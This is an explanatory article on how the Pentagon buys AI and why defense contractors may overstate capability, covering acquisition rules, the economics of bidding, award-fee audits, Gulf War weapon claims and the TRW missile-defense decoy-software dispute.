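# Defense contractors' claims about AI capability: incentives, record and oversight

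## How the Pentagon buys AI and what sellers claim about it

Defense contractors' claims about AI capability are statements companies make to military buyers about what their artificial intelligence products can do, how reliably, and in what conditions. The company has usually seen its product succeed and fail many times before the buyer sees it, and it earns more when the buyer thinks well of the product. An overstatement is a claim that goes beyond the seller's evidence, whatever the reason. Most of the evidence outsiders can check concerns the United States, where the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, publishes its findings.

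The buyer is the Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon after its headquarters. In September 2025 President Trump gave it a secondary title, Department of War, which its officials now use in announcements. Formally changing the name would take an act of Congress, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). The department's central AI office began in 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and became the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office under a December 2021 order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). It became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), after Trump told federal agencies to write "super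 intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not mark a technical milestone, and researchers mostly use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human ability.

### One purchase, step by step

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), Purdue University researchers Lugo and Davis followed a hypothetical program through the planning stage of the software acquisition pathway, a set of Pentagon rules for buying software in short cycles of building and testing. The program would combine camera images, radar and intercepted signals and recommend targets to a human operator, who would make the final decision. Its software would have to run on computers close to the fighting, where connections fail.

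A purchase starts with a need. The Army might decide, for example, that its analysts take too long to find targets. A joint council of senior officers used to validate these needs through a formal process. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has abolished that process, as Defense Daily reported in *DoD Axes JCIDS In New Memo Aimed At Accelerating Requirements Process*, and the 2026 defense act ends the council's validation of each service's requirements, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. The Army now largely decides for itself what it needs. On the software pathway, it writes a short requirements document and makes an agreement with the future users.

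A program manager then plans the purchase with a lead engineer and specialists in testing, cybersecurity and contracting. They write strategies for buying, testing, securing and maintaining the software. A decision authority, the official who approves the program at each decision point, signs off on the plan and accepts its risks. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) describes how Hegseth reorganized this chain in November 2025 so that it runs directly from the program manager to a portfolio acquisition executive, who is responsible for a group of related programs.

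Next a contracting officer publishes a solicitation, which tells companies what the government wants and how it will judge their offers. Companies answer with proposals, which put their claims on the official record. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that companies sometimes also bring agencies AI features that nobody had asked for. One civilian agency, for example, bought maintenance software and got a chatbot with it. Officials then have no written requirement to check the seller's claims against.

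Evaluators compare the proposals, and the contracting officer makes the award. Officials can ask for proof before they commit much money. Managers of Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to pick out possible targets in imagery, told GAO that they gave fairly small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before awarding larger contracts.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) defines two main stages of testing. Contractors and government testers run developmental tests while a system is being developed, to see whether the design meets its specification. The undersecretary for research and engineering oversees these tests. In operational tests, military users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for its mission. Each service has its own organization for operational testing. By statute, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose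 staff Hegseth cut in 2025, must approve test plans only for major programs, so a small software purchase can proceed without that approval.

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) explains that, for AI, the Pentagon's test manual also requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, because a model can do very well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones.

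Before the software can run on a military network, an official must sign an authorization to operate, which accepts the security risk on the government's behalf. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. In the Army, a tool cleared for the office network needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it in the field. Yet in January 2026 Hegseth told the AI office to get vendors' newest models into use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. He had given his reasoning in an earlier speech, which Defense News quoted in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, accepting more flawed purchases spares troops the danger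 of fighting without new equipment. That trade is sound when the old equipment is worse than an imperfect new system, which can be established only by measuring both.

Test results can become obsolete after a system is fielded. A model's accuracy may fall as the terrain, the weather or the enemy's habits change, which engineers call drift, or the vendor may update or replace the model. Lugo and Davis compared their targeting program with an ordinary flight-planning program under the same rules. The rules served general software needs such as cybersecurity reasonably well, but they gave weak guidance or none on when to retrain a model, how to trace its versions and how to manage drift, so each program office has to work these out for itself.

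### The sellers and their combined systems

Traditional defense companies such as Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX build aircraft, missiles and radars and increasingly put AI into them. Palantir, a newer company, sells software that combines data from many sources, and it built the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and control. Anduril, also newer, makes drones and the software that runs them. Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and sell them mainly to civilians. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of these frontier AI companies, worth up to $200 million each.

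The prime contractor on a program is the company that holds the main contract with the government and is responsible for its subcontractors. A systems integrator combines parts from several makers into one working system, and the prime contractor often does this job too.

The invented targeting program could draw on every kind of seller. A traditional company might supply the radar, a firm like Palantir might supply the software that merges the feeds, and a frontier company might supply the model that drafts the recommendation. Suppose that in separate tests the radar picks up 90% of real targets, the merging software handles 95% of its inputs correctly, and the model handles 97% correctly. If their failures are independent, the full system is right about 83% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97), but the model's developer can truthfully advertise 97%.

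Even the 83% figure is a guess. Failures in real systems tend to occur together. For example, fog that hides a vehicle from the camera also spoils the image that the model has to read. The model may have to run on smaller computers than its developer tested it on. A human reviewer might catch many of the errors, or might approve recommendations too quickly to catch any. Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated AI purchases told GAO that the quality of a vendor's service affects results more than the quality of the algorithm. The only way to learn how the combined system performs is to test it as a whole, with the people who will use it.

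### Contract routes and the evidence each requires

Standard contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general rulebook for purchases. Officials can agree on a fixed price when they can define the work well, or reimburse the company's costs when they cannot. They decide in the solicitation and the contract how much proof the seller must provide. For example, Maven's early contracts contained too few AI requirements for managers to hold vendors accountable, but later ones included more.

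The Pentagon uses a shorter procedure to buy commercial products, meaning those that companies already sell or offer to the general public. If the Pentagon has bought a product as a commercial item before, the earlier contract normally establishes that it is commercial, under the Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 12*. Commercial status depends on the market, so a product can qualify without ever having worked in military conditions. Officials can also use a commercial solutions opening, a broad call in which they describe a problem and companies propose products to solve it. The 2026 defense act expanded the use of these openings, according to Nextgov's commentary *NDAA* (2026).

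An other transaction agreement is a binding contract that is exempt from most federal procurement rules. Congress allows the Pentagon to use one for research, for a prototype and, if the prototype succeeds, for production without a new competition. Since March 2025 it has been the default way to buy on the software pathway, according to MITRE's *Acquiring Commercial Solutions*. Contracting officials write the terms they think necessary instead of using standard ones. In GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), Pentagon officials praised this flexibility but said that it brings less oversight of contractors' costs and that many programs switch to standard contracts for production.

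Of these routes, only the other transaction agreement legally requires a successful prototype before the large order. This safeguard is limited because the people who write the agreement also decide what counts as success. In *Expanding Other Transaction Authority*, written for MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, Kwastel and Murphy (2026) argue that Congress should drop the prototype condition for purely commercial products. Their reason is that an established product needs no further development. This is convincing for accounting software, but much less so for a language model that is well established in offices and new to a command post.

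### Four kinds of claim

A demonstration shows that a system did something at least once. On November 19, 2026, Near Earth Autonomy flew a Black Hawk helicopter that avoided obstacles, followed terrain at 300 feet and assessed unprepared landing zones by itself, while operators supervised from the ground. The company's announcement appeared on the trade site Soldier Systems (2026). The flight is good evidence that the functions exist and work together, which is notable because Honeywell, Moog and XP Services are also partners on the aircraft. The announcement does not give the number of attempts or failures, so a reader cannot tell how often the helicopter would complete the same flight in bad weather or under fire.

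A claim of predictive accuracy means little without the base rate, which is how often the thing being predicted occurs. Suppose a company's model finds 95% of the missile launchers in a set of test images and raises a false alarm on 5% of the images without one. If it performs equally well on 100,000 real images, of which 100 contain a launcher, it will find 95 of those 100 and also flag 4,995 empty images, so fewer than two in every hundred alerts will be real. A buyer also needs to know who chose the test images and whether they resemble those from the field.

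Companies with customers can point to a record of use. When the Department of Veterans Affairs began a trial of identity checks by the company CLEAR in October 2026, CLEAR cited more than 16 years of work in places such as airports and more than 43 million members. Long use makes gross failure unlikely, because customers would probably have noticed. It is weaker evidence about error rates, which users may never see. A record from one setting also applies to another only as far as the two are similar, and a military unit under attack may lack an airport's good lighting and staff who can step in.

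The last kind of claim is a promise of future performance. In October 2026 OKSI, which makes software for unmanned vehicles, announced a collaboration with the chipmaker Qualcomm. OKSI's chief executive said that with the two firms' products, autonomy "stops being a multiyear development program and becomes a design-in decision". Nobody can test such a statement when it is made, but the military routinely buys on promises. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the Pentagon's fast track for prototypes and early fielding with immature technologies, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Seven of eight programs still on that track had technologies that remained immature.

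### Lying, optimism and selective reporting

Any of these claims can be overstated, and the check that will work depends on why the seller overstated it. If the seller knows the claim is false, the remedy is to deter lying through access to the company's internal records, protection for employees who report it, and penalties. The main American law for this is the False Claims Act, which penalizes knowingly false claims for government payment and lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot protect itself by refusing to look at its own test results.

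Penalties do little to prevent overly optimistic claims that sellers believe. An engineer who has seen a prototype improve every month may sincerely but wrongly expect it to be ready in a year. Buyers therefore need an independent test before they make a large commitment, and payments that depend on results. Buyers are also prone to overoptimism. GAO's 2025 testing review found that weapons programs regularly begin with unrealistic business cases, including officials' optimistic assumptions about how systems will perform in tests.

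Selective reporting is harder to catch because every statement can be true. If a company flies a drone at a target 20 times, hits it 12 times and publishes film of three hits, a fact-checker or lawyer will find nothing false in the film. It helps if the buyer and the company agree before the first flight on the number of runs and the conditions, and that the buyer will receive all the results.

A buyer who discovers after delivery that a system falls short often cannot tell which of these happened, because the shortfall looks the same in each case. Telling them apart requires the company's records of what it measured and when.

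## Why overstating can pay: contracts, investors and procurement research

A company bidding for a military contract benefits immediately from a strong claim, but it faces consequences for a wrong one only later, and only if someone finds out. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly in weapons, public works and oil leases. Their arguments also apply to AI, where good performance is harder to define than the range of a missile.

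### The arithmetic of one bid

Suppose a contract would bring a company $20 million in profit, and the company has a 30% chance of winning it by describing its product accurately and a 50% chance by overstating. On average, the accurate bid is worth $6 million (0.30 × $20 million) and the overstated bid $10 million, before any penalty.

This calculation assumes that the government can catch the company only if it wins, since nobody fields a losing product. If p is the chance that the government then catches the overstatement, and F is what this costs the company, the overstated bid is worth 0.50 × (20 − pF) million dollars. That is more than the accurate bid's $6 million whenever pF is below $8 million. If the government catches one winner in ten, F has to exceed $80 million, four times the profit, for the accurate bid to be worth more. If it catches four in ten, F has to exceed only $20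 million. Better testing can therefore allow much smaller fines to deter overstatement.

The calculation changes when rivals exaggerate too. Suppose an accurate bid among exaggerated ones wins 15% of the time, and one more exaggerated bid wins 30%. Overstating is now profitable until the expected penalty, pF, reaches $10 million, so if the chance of being penalized is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $100 million to deter it. Otherwise every company exaggerates, each has the same 30% chance of winning as if all had been accurate, and the buyer learns very little from the proposals.

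A larger F deters only sellers who know that they are exaggerating.

### Buying in and the winner's curse

In *The Weapons Acquisition Process*, the Harvard economists Peck and Scherer (1962) compared promises with results in 12 American weapons programs. On average, development cost 3.2 times the original estimate and took about a third longer than planned. They attributed this partly to competition for the first contract, which rewarded optimistic promises about cost, schedule and performance. In one version of this, which federal procurement rules call "buying in," a company bids less than it expects to spend, then recovers the difference through contract changes or overpriced follow-on work.

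A seller can do the same with capability by promising a detection rate it has not reached, winning the contract, and then asking for more time or a looser requirement. This works only if the buyer is reluctant to switch suppliers. The buyer has reason to be, because by then the winner has staff with security clearances, a working connection to the military's data and months of experience, and a replacement would have to start again.

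Overstated claims can also win contracts when nobody intends to exaggerate. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three petroleum engineers, described how this happens in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971), after oil companies had earned poor returns on offshore leases bought at auction. Even if the companies' estimates of the oil were right on average, the winner tended to be the company that had overestimated the most. Economists call this the winner's curse.

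For example, five companies might offer AI models that each find 80% of targets. Each company tests its model on a limited set of images and honestly reports the result, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 5 percentage points. The highest of the five reported figures will average about 86%, so a buyer who chooses that model and trusts its reported figure will, on average, overestimate it by about six points. With ten bidders, the average gap grows to almost eight points.

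An oil company that overbids loses its own money, so it learns to bid lower. Where the government reimburses a contractor's costs, taxpayers absorb much of the loss and the contractor learns less from it. A cheap remedy is for the buyer to retest the leading products on fresh data. Selection does not inflate the new scores, because they were not used to choose the shortlist.

### Quality that nobody can write into the contract

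Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should hire a private company to provide a service, using prisons as their main example. A contract can specify the number of beds, but not everything that makes a prison well run. In their model, a manager can work on cutting costs, which harms the quality that the contract leaves out, or on improving that quality. A private contractor keeps all of the savings, but it must renegotiate with the government to profit from an improvement, and then it gets half of the gain. So it cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. A public employee has weak incentives to do either.

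They concluded that contracting out is most dangerous where cost cuts do serious harm that the contract cannot prevent, and most attractive where innovation matters a lot. Military AI has both features. A contract can demand 95% accuracy on an agreed set of images, but specifying how a model should behave in conditions nobody foresaw is much harder. A developer that skimps on testing for rare conditions keeps the savings and still reports 95%. The buyer may be even worse off than in their economic model, which assumes that both sides can observe quality but cannot prove it in court.

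Rogerson (1989), in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*, explained why so much depends on the first competition. The government cannot easily price a good idea in advance, so it rewards the best design with profitable production contracts. He estimated the size of these prizes for 12 major aerospace systems from movements in the competing companies' stock prices. Prizes give companies a reason to invest in research, but they also concentrate the reward at selection, when evidence about the product is thinnest. If the $20 million in the example were only the first installment of such a prize, the penalty needed to deter overstatement would rise in proportion to the full prize.

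### Why program officials may share the optimism

Rogerson's *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (1994) treats the government as several parties with different aims. A military service that wants a weapon has to persuade civilian leaders and Congress to pay for it, so it has its own reasons to present the weapon favorably.

The best-known evidence of such behavior comes from civilian projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded estimates in almost nine out of ten, by 28% on average across the whole sample, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism bias, in which planners sincerely expect too much, from strategic misrepresentation, in which they deliberately skew the figures to win approval. He and his colleagues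 favored strategic misrepresentation as the explanation, since honest errors should include overestimates as well as underestimates and should shrink with experience.

*Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) weakens that inference by showing that selection alone can produce the same pattern. Projects whose estimates happen to be too low are more likely to win approval, so approved projects will tend to run over even if every planner was honest. This is the winner's curse again, with the government choosing among projects. Buyers should still discount forecasts when past projects have overrun, but they can't tell from the overruns alone who was lying.

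The Pentagon's budget system also discourages officials from questioning contractors' claims. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), officials have to secure funding years ahead, before they fully understand whether a program's plan is sound, and then hurry to commit the money so that another program does not get it. GAO concluded that the department too often measures success by money spent. A program manager who openly questions a contractor's forecast therefore puts the program's budget at risk, and may have moved to another post before tests can confirm the doubt.

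GAO's annual assessment, published in July 2026, shows signs of the same optimism in official schedules. The auditors examined 32 major programs that were between the start of development and early production. Over the previous year, two had officially postponed their first usable capability by more than 12 months. Eight others had postponed earlier steps, such as operational testing, but left the date for that capability largely unchanged. GAO expects more delays. Across the whole portfolio, the 43 programs that had delivered a first usable capability took an average of 11 years to do so, and 17 that had not were expected to take more than 12.

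The 18 programs that entered the fast track with immature technologies are consistent with this. The Pentagon rates maturity on a nine-step scale, and GAO generally counts a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some of the 18 entered with technologies at level 3 or 4, roughly the laboratory stage. Another 11 programs began without identifying their critical technologies. The Army took seven years to identify them for the XM30, a new infantry vehicle, and then found that several were immature. Officials cannot ask a seller for evidence about the risky parts of a system until they have identified those parts. These figures cover weapons of all kinds, and they do not distinguish exaggeration by companies from optimism among officials.

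### Award fees for programs that fell short

On some contracts the Pentagon reimburses a company's costs and adds an award fee based on officials' judgment of its work. In principle a company that promised too much would lose much of this fee. For *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), GAO auditors randomly sampled 93 of 597 contracts that were active between 1999 and 2003 and included at least one action worth $10 million or more. They questioned the officials in charge of each contract and, for major programs, compared the fees with the results.

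Contractors had received 90% of the available award fee on the median contract, and GAO put the total paid at about $8 billion. They received 70% or less of the fee in only 9% of evaluation periods. On about half of the award-fee contracts, officials gave companies another chance at fees they had failed to earn, worth $669 million in total.

The Comanche helicopter, the F/A-22 and Joint Strike Fighter aircraft, and a missile-warning satellite system all suffered delays, technical problems and sharply higher costs. Their main contractors still received between 74% and 100% of the fees on offer, a total of $1.7 billion. The satellite contractor received the lowest share, 74%, even though the program's research costs had almost doubled.

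Part of the reason was what officials chose to reward. One Navy shipbuilding contract based half of its award fee, $28 million, on management matters such as the contractor's responsiveness and the accuracy of its proposals. Earlier research that GAO reviewed also found that many evaluators started from the full fee and looked for reasons to deduct. Officials believed that the fees improved performance on an estimated 77% of contracts, but the Pentagon had collected no data to confirm this.

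The Pentagon replied that paying part of the fee for satisfactory work was fair, though most of it should go to excellent work. The government also causes some delays, for example by changing what it wants, so a high fee on a late program doesn't prove that the fee was undeserved. GAO also measured performance, not whether the companies' claims were true. But the audit does show that companies lost little when their programs fell short, which means a low F in the bid example.

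Officials can write tougher contracts that tie fees to results. The contractor for the Airborne Laser, an aircraft meant to shoot down missiles, had received 95% of its award fee despite rising costs and delays. In 2002 the Missile Defense Agency tied the fee to a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the date and got none of the $73.6 million. For a ground-based missile interceptor, the agency offered $25 million for success in one of the first two flight tests and required the contractor to credit the government $15 million for a miss. GAO found only these two cases of such terms in its sample.

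Congress later cut the Joint Strike Fighter's budget by almost $65 million in one year because of the fees its managers had carried over, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*. The aircraft is now called the F-35, and in June 2026 GAO reported that its program had recently paid contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to speed up deliveries. Contractors could earn some of that money even if they delivered an aircraft up to 60 days late.

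### Manufacturers' claims and Gulf War data

The 1991 Gulf War allowed a more direct test of companies' claims. For *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), GAO auditors combined the Air Force's strike records with the Defense Intelligence Agency's damage assessments and interviewed more than 100 pilots. They then compared statements by seven manufacturers with the data.

| Manufacturer and product | Claim | What GAO found |
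| --- | --- | --- |
| Lockheed, F-117 stealth aircraft | On the first night, 30 aircraft struck 37 important targets and collapsed Iraq's air defenses | Reported hits on 21 of the 37; Iraq's rate of shooting down aircraft did not fall markedly until day five |
| Texas Instruments, Paveway III laser-guided bomb | One target, one bomb | Four bombs per target on average in a sample of 20, and never fewer than two |
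| Grumman, A-6E attack aircraft | Finds and destroys targets in any weather, day or night | Clouds, haze, smoke, dust and humidity limited its sensors |
| General Dynamics, F-16 fighter | Any mission in any weather, day or night | The same conditions impaired its guided weapons and sometimes made them unusable |

The F-117's accuracy shows how a figure can mislead without being invented. The Pentagon reported that 80% of the bombs the aircraft dropped had hit their targets, and Lockheed called this unprecedented. GAO put the chance that a planned strike would hit its target at 41% to 60%. Much of the gap arises because the Pentagon's figure counted only bombs dropped, while GAO's counted all planned strikes. Aircraft released their bombs on only about 75% of scheduled strikes, which lowers the rate from 80% to 60%. About a third of the reported hits also lacked supporting evidence or conflicted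 with other records, and removing those lowers the rate to about 40%. A commander deciding how many aircraft to send needs the rate for planned strikes, though an engineer may care most about the bombs dropped.

The bomb comparison is weaker evidence of overstatement. Crews may have dropped a second bomb as insurance, so they may have used more bombs than they needed. GAO said only that it could not validate the slogan, and it found that guided bombs clearly required fewer attempts than unguided ones. The auditors had damage assessments for only 357 of 862 strategic targets. They picked the seven statements to illustrate discrepancies, so nobody can calculate from them how often manufacturers overstate.

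*GAO Launches a Dud*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attacked the 1996 summary of the study as terrible military advice. It objected that GAO had left the impression that stealth aircraft and guided bombs did no better than older, cheaper systems. That is a fair complaint about how readers might use the study, but it doesn't refute the study's comparison of claims with records. GAO itself wrote that the performance of some advanced weapons "may well have been unprecedented".

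The delay in correcting the claims did more harm than any single figure. In 1993 the Pentagon cited the success of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs in the war as a reason for its procurement plans. GAO finished its classified study in 1996 and published most of it in 1997, six years after the war. Representative John Dingell, who had requested the study, said that taxpayers should not have had to wait years, The Spokesman-Review reported.

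### What changes for start-ups

A traditional contractor earns its money mainly from the contract, but a start-up can gain much more from how the contract affects its investors. Venture capital firms put about $49 billion into defense technology in 2025, up from about $27 billion in 2024, according to PitchBook figures in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "The rise of the military-technology complex".

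*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) traced the revenue of the two fastest-growing AI contractors through procurement records. Anduril's defense revenue rose from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in fiscal year 2025, and Palantir's reached $903 million. Lockheed Martin's was $76 billion. A 2026 funding round valued Anduril at $60 billion, about 66 times its defense revenue. Palantir's market value in February 2026 was $324 billion, more than four of the five largest traditional contractors. These valuations show how much a company can gain by appearing likely to succeed. They are not evidence of overstatement, because both companies have other customers and have grown as fast as investors hoped.

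In the bid example, overstating pays as long as the expected penalty, pF, is below 40% of the value of winning. Suppose the award would raise a start-up's value by $100 million, counting the investors it would attract. The expected penalty would then have to exceed $40 million to deter overstating, which means a penalty of more than $400 million if the chance of detection is one in ten. Many start-ups would go bankrupt before paying that much, so the government has to rely on catching their overstatements early or on penalizing individuals.

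Investors have reason to look for false claims, since they lose money when a company fails. But a venture fund spreads its money over many companies and expects most of its profit from a few, so it can back a product with a one-in-five chance of working. Those odds are too low for a unit that would depend on the product in combat.

New companies also have little record of use, so they depend more on demonstrations. In a commercial solutions opening, companies can pitch with short papers, slides and video. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, officials can judge each proposal on its merits instead of against fixed criteria. This suits products that officials had not thought to request. It also lets the company choose what to show, and it can use the same video to pitch to investors.

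Former officials can give a young company credibility it lacks. Rhombus Power, which sells predictions of war, has such advisers. Former officials know what the military needs and who makes the decisions, which can improve a product. But their reputations are little evidence of the product's error rate, which they may never have measured.

People also move from industry into government. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army in September 2025. Toh and Ayoub report that he promised to stay out of most matters affecting Anduril's finances and to give up his remaining stock. The Army also commissioned four technology executives, including Palantir's chief technology officer, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI. The Army says they have no part in its contracts. Even with those limits, some of the people advising the Army on how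 much AI to use work for companies that sell it.

Much of the new companies' business runs through other transaction agreements. Pentagon awards under these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures cited in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025). These totals include traditional contractors and many products other than AI. An earlier GAO review found that the agreements' exemptions help attract commercial technology firms. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Obama and encouraged the use of these agreements in some cases, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a poorly written agreement makes it very hard to hold a contractor accountable. GAO found in 2025 that the Pentagon does not track information it would need to judge whether the agreements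 work as intended, so it is hard to tell which view the results support.

The government also knows less about what these companies spend. Contractors normally have to certify their cost data on large contracts awarded without competition, but sellers of commercial products are exempt. Toh and Gledhill note that the Army's licenses for Palantir's Maven Smart System count as commercial. Companies respond to such disclosure rules. TransDigm, a maker of spare parts, arranged for 95% of its military contracts between January 2017 and June 2019 to fall below the threshold for certified data, and the Pentagon's inspector general found $20.8 million in excess profits. That case concerned prices, but companies could plan around testing rules too.

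### Reasons for restraint, and the cost of delay

A company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon for decades has a lot to lose from one bad product. In the bid example, if exposure would cost the company $100 million in future profit, overstating would be unprofitable even without a fine. The research that GAO reviewed in 2005 found that future contracts can motivate companies more than extra profit on the current one.

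Reputation restrains a seller more when the buyer can go elsewhere. Five companies receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract obligations, and some weapons have only one maker. Reputation should work better in software, where several firms can often do the job. The Army moved its troubled augmented-reality headset contract from Microsoft to Anduril, but only after about seven years. The wish for future contracts can also discourage a company from admitting faults, because doing so may lose it the next award.

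Companies that develop products with their own money have a stronger defense against the charge of overstating. Anduril has promoted this approach since its early years, with investors paying for development and the military buying a finished product. Such a company has no development bill to inflate, and it pays for its own failures, so it has good reason to find faults early. This largely removes buying in on development costs, but it does less to prevent exaggerated performance claims, because a company that has already spent $200 million on a drone has an even greater need for a customer.

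The industry's broadest argument, which Hegseth also makes, is that caution leads to deaths too. GAO agrees that slow buying does serious damage. In April 2026, the Space Force canceled a new ground control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion in spending. Long procedures did not prevent this failure, which has left the military unable to fully use some advanced functions of satellites already in orbit.

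But much of that slowness begins with untested promises. When officials accept an optimistic plan, they find the problems late, and fixing them then takes longer than an early test would have. The F-15EX fighter entered the fast track with its critical technologies at readiness level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years, though it was an easy case because it was a new version of a fighter that had flown for decades. Still, GAO recommended in July 2026 that every program on a rapid path start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

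## Missile-defense software and the dispute over decoys, 1997 to 2002

In the 1990s the Pentagon paid competing companies to develop a kill vehicle, the part of a defensive missile that destroys an incoming warhead in space by hitting it. By 1997 two prime contractors remained, Boeing and Raytheon. An attacker can release balloons and other decoys along with a warhead, so the vehicle needs software that can tell them apart. TRW, a subcontractor, wrote that software for Boeing. Nira Schwartz, a former TRW engineer, accused TRW of lying about how well it worked.

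GAO published two reports on the dispute on February 28, 2002, both titled *Missile Defense*. GAO-02-125 deals with Schwartz's allegations, and GAO-02-124 deals with those of Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

### How the software chose a target

Boeing's sensor was an array of silicon detectors that measured infrared radiation, which all warm objects give off. It recorded a separate signal for each object over tens of seconds. The signal depended on how hot the object was and whether it was spinning or tumbling.

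Before a flight, TRW's engineers ran simulations to predict the features that each type of object would show, which they called reference data. The software extracted the same features from the real signals, compared them with the reference data and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. In a real interception, the vehicle would steer into the top-ranked object. Current image-recognition models mostly learn from labeled examples instead, but they also depend on new targets resembling the ones their developers prepared for.

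### Schwartz's allegations

TRW hired Schwartz in September 1995. She helped evaluate a planned addition to the software, the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor, which TRW wanted to use to extract extra features from the signals. A Kalman filter is a mathematical method for estimating something that changes over time, such as an object's position, from noisy measurements. In February 1996 Schwartz told the company that the filter had failed to extract these features in tests on various objects an enemy might deploy, and she demanded that TRW inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act.

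She later alleged that TRW had also misled the Pentagon about its basic software and misrepresented the 1997 flight test. According to AFP's *Fired Engineer Says TRW Faked Anti-Missile Test Results* (2000), she said that the technology had repeatedly failed tests while her superiors insisted that it performed adequately. *Military Contractor Faked Tests Millions Wasted*, by the advocacy group Taxpayers for Common Sense, reports her claim that TRW certified a success rate above 95% when the true rate was 5% to 15%. GAO did not confirm these figures, which mean little without a list of the decoys involved.

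TRW denied manipulating the flight data. It had dropped the filter in October 1996, and its officials said that the kill vehicle's computer lacked the speed and memory to run it. The following month Nichols Research, a company that helped the Pentagon monitor the contractors, concluded that the filter was unlikely to improve the software. This seemed to support Schwartz, but Nichols had built its own version without TRW's detailed design. In 1998, after talking to TRW's engineers, Nichols corrected its version and found that the filter could perform well against simple threats. It still expected poor results when engineers did not know the target well in advance. Schwartz's warning therefore had a technical basis, but the filter's limits do not prove that TRW lied.

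### The June 1997 flight

In Integrated Flight Test 1A, an early developmental test, a rocket carried Boeing's sensor above the atmosphere, where it flew past a mock warhead and eight decoys. No intercept was attempted. The main aims were to learn whether the sensor worked in space and to collect data. Just before the launch, program officials decided to use the data to assess TRW's software as well, although the tools for that assessment were not ready. A Boeing engineer later had to track the objects by hand.

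The sensor ran too warm because something obstructed the flow of cooling gas. Its power supply also produced electrical noise that looked like extra objects, and false alarms exceeded Boeing's limit by more than 200 to 1. GAO hired experts at Utah State University, who concluded that the design was sound and that the heat had shortened the detection range by only about 7%. They also found that the sensor measured infrared energy much less precisely in one of its two wavelength bands. That loss of precision matters more than the loss of range for software that compares measurements with predictions.

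Boeing reported collecting signals for about 54 seconds, and TRW based its announced success on about a third of them. Most of the excluded data came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating. Gaps in those signals would have made the software drop the objects and start again, so Boeing concentrated on the later period, when the signals were continuous. This engineering reason is plausible, but an interceptor in a real attack would have to handle such gaps.

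The missing final seconds of data are harder to explain. Schwartz alleged that the contractors left them out because the software was choosing a decoy. Government-funded scientists who reviewed the software said TRW had stopped using the data when objects began leaving the sensor's view, but GAO found that the excluded data began several seconds earlier. Boeing said the images blurred as the sensor flew past, which would not happen to a vehicle heading straight for its target. GAO could not confirm that the contractors had used all the unblurred data.

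In 1998 the contractors published an analysis that used a few more seconds of data. One decoy rose in the ranking, but the mock warhead stayed on top. The analysis still omitted part of the flight, so GAO could not tell whether a decoy would have ranked first in the missing data. TRW also told GAO that a newer version of its software had picked the mock warhead from an expanded set of signals shortly before the August 1997 report, but GAO found no such analysis in that report.

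### What the contractors disclosed, and when

| Date | New information in writing |
| --- | --- |
| August 13, 1997 | The sensor detected the objects, and the software identified the mock warhead |
| August 22, 1997 | "Excellent" sensor performance, but also poor cooling, power-supply noise, many false alarms and some lost data |
| December 11, 1997 | Lower detection probability than expected, inconsistent calibration, low software confidence about two objects, and a late rise in one object's rank |
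| April 1, 1998 | The software result used about a third of the signals, and a module for filling gaps in the data had failed |

The contractors' August 22 document used the word "excellent" in its summary and described the faults in the body. Boeing defended the word, telling GAO that it knew of no other sensor that could have produced any useful data at those temperatures. The contractors also stated in the document that the sensor had met Boeing's requirement for detection probability, but Boeing's chief scientist later said that the flight was too short to measure this accurately.

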